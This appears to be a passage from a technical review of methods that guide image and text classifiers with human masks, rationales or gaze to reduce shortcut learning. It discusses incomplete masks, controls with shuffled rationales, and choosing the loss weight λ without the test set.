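The plant results make all the methods that use masks look better than they are, because Heo and colleagues had no images from outside the laboratory and tested on images in which they had replaced the masked background with a constant colour. On skin lesions, the combined method raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a coloured patch from 55.9% to 69.6%. But it lowered accuracy on cancerous lesions from 79.6% to 70.4%, a serious drawback in a screening tool.

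### Altered inputs when the marks are incomplete

If a mask covers only part of a shortcut, the model can still use the rest. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* compared masks that covered the whole misleading square with masks that covered only part of it. One of the methods adds training images with the masked area altered. The table shows accuracy gains in percentage points.

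| Method | Digits, full mask | Digits, partial mask | Clothing, full mask | Clothing, partial mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 19.9 | 19.6 | 31.1 | 24.2 |
| Altered images | 20.0 | 6.7 | 29.4 | 3.4 |

Adding altered images lost most of its benefit because the rest of the square still revealed the label. The gradient penalty was far more robust. This result may not apply to a word list, because removing part of a square differs from missing one of several unrelated clues.

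Heo and colleagues had masks for only one known shortcut in the skin-lesion images, the coloured patch, and still saw gains. Their method doesn't penalise the use of unmarked areas, so if the masks miss a shortcut, the model can still use it, but the omission doesn't suppress useful evidence. They leave systematic tests of incomplete masks to future work.

Marks for *relevant* words carry a different risk, because some methods treat everything unmarked as irrelevant. The "Painful" sentence, with only "Painful" and "riveting" marked, shows what each method would do:

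- Sufficiency would train the model to predict "positive" from "Painful" and "riveting" alone. It would put no direct pressure on "but", which stays in the full sentence. If the list had marked only "Painful", however, the model would have to learn that this word by itself indicates a positive review.
- Uncertainty would remove the two marked words and train the model to be undecided about the rest. The rest includes "but", "rewarded" and "accomplished", so the model would learn to disregard good evidence.
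- Perturbing all the unmarked words would train the model to give the same answer whatever replaced "but". This also suppresses missed evidence (PINs), and the model can't avoid it by changing its attributions.

A developer with an incomplete sentiment list should therefore avoid the last two methods. Perturbation is better suited to a list of words that should not matter, such as the identity terms in Liu and Avci's toxicity classifier.

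### Controls that separate real reliance from gaming

A rise in plausibility and a small gain in accuracy can both occur without the model using the marked evidence. Four controls address the main alternative explanations:

- Training on shuffled or random rationales shows whether the position of the marks matters. The real marks need to beat both the shuffled ones and training without any.
- Checking with a second attribution method can reveal gaming. It should work differently from the guided one, since a related gradient method may share its weaknesses. This check was missing from Faruqui and Dubey's tests on chest X-rays.
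- Testing on out-of-domain data shows whether the model has stopped using patterns specific to its training source. Test data from the same source can reward a model for keeping a shortcut.
- Choosing λ without the test set prevents chance variation from looking like a benefit.

Shuffling rationales between images keeps some useful information, because the marks still show where people usually look, such as near the centre. Randomly rearranging the marks within each image removes that pattern too.

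### Shuffled controls in 2026

Two studies from 2026 compared the accuracy of models trained with real human marks, shuffled marks and no marks. In *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis*, Wang, Uddin and Santosh (2026) trained networks to recognise three types of abnormality from a few examples of each. Their explanation loss encouraged Grad-CAM heatmaps to match regions marked by experts. For the control, they randomly permuted the heatmaps before computing the loss.

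In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026), Sarch, Campbell and colleagues recorded where people looked as they read charts, counted objects and searched pictures. They had a large model use these fixations to write reasoning with image coordinates, then fine-tuned a smaller model on that reasoning. In the version described here, the large model had to turn every fixation into a reasoning step.

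| Task | No human marks | Real marks | Shuffled marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 89.2% | 92.1% | 84.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 56.2% | 76.1% | 60.4% |
| Questions about images | 64.2% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

On brain scans, the real regions helped and the permuted heatmaps made results worse, so the position of the marks mattered. On chest X-rays, the network trained with permuted heatmaps still beat the network trained without marks by 4.2 points. About a fifth of the 19.9-point gain from the real marks might therefore be a general effect of the extra loss term. The 19.9-point gain appeared only with five examples per class. With three, the gain was 2.2 points, and with one, Wang and colleagues found slightly worse results than without marks.

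The gaze results show plausibility without better performance. The model trained on real fixations pointed to places where people had looked, with an alignment score of 1.04, compared with 0.01 for the model trained on shuffled fixations. But it was no more accurate than the shuffled model, and both did much worse than the model trained without gaze.

Sarch and colleagues got better results when the large model could choose which fixations to use and add other locations. Its accuracy was 65.3%, 1.1 points above the version without gaze. They did not run a shuffled version of this more flexible method, so the gain could have another cause. After further training with rewards for correct answers, both models reached 68.8%, although the gaze-trained model still matched human gaze better.

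Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, trained an image transformer to match its attention rollout to maps of where people look. Training on these maps raised agreement with human attention more than training on shuffled maps did, while classification accuracy stayed level. These results don't show whether the model now relies on different evidence. Accuracy was likely to stay level because the classifier was frozen and the training penalised changes to its input, the model's final representation. Knights also measured agreement using only rollout, the same method used in training.

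Results are more favourable in robot control. *GazeAct* (2026) compared real human gaze with three artificial attention targets: uniform attention, attention concentrated at the centre of the image and the output of a general program that predicts eye-catching areas. Robots trained on real gaze had the highest success rate on every task. Real gaze therefore helped by more than directing attention to the centre or to conspicuous objects, though the comparison did not include shuffled gaze.

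A random control can also reveal that a method's gains barely depend on correct marks. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, a method called CDEP improved accuracy on digits by 18.2 points with correct masks and 17.8 points with arbitrary ones.

### Choosing λ without the test set

Trying several values of λ and reporting the best test result exaggerates the benefit of guidance. Suppose five values are equally good, but chance shifts each measured accuracy by about one point. On average, the best of the five will look 1.2 points better than it is. Averaging over several datasets doesn't remove this bias if the researchers choose a new λ for each dataset.

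For the planted-shortcut experiments, Dembinsky and colleagues say in their main text that they chose λ by accuracy on the test set with random clues, although their appendix mentions the validation set. If they used the test set, the 4.8-point gain from Sufficiency is probably somewhat too high. The finding about attribution losses would be stronger, because those losses produced only small gains even with this advantage.

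Ferreira and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing λ from the classification loss on held-out SST sentences, but that loss gives little guidance about performance on other sources. Developers who have labelled data from several sources can use one to choose λ and keep the rest for testing. With only one source, they can fix λ in advance, as Knights did by weighting the two losses equally.
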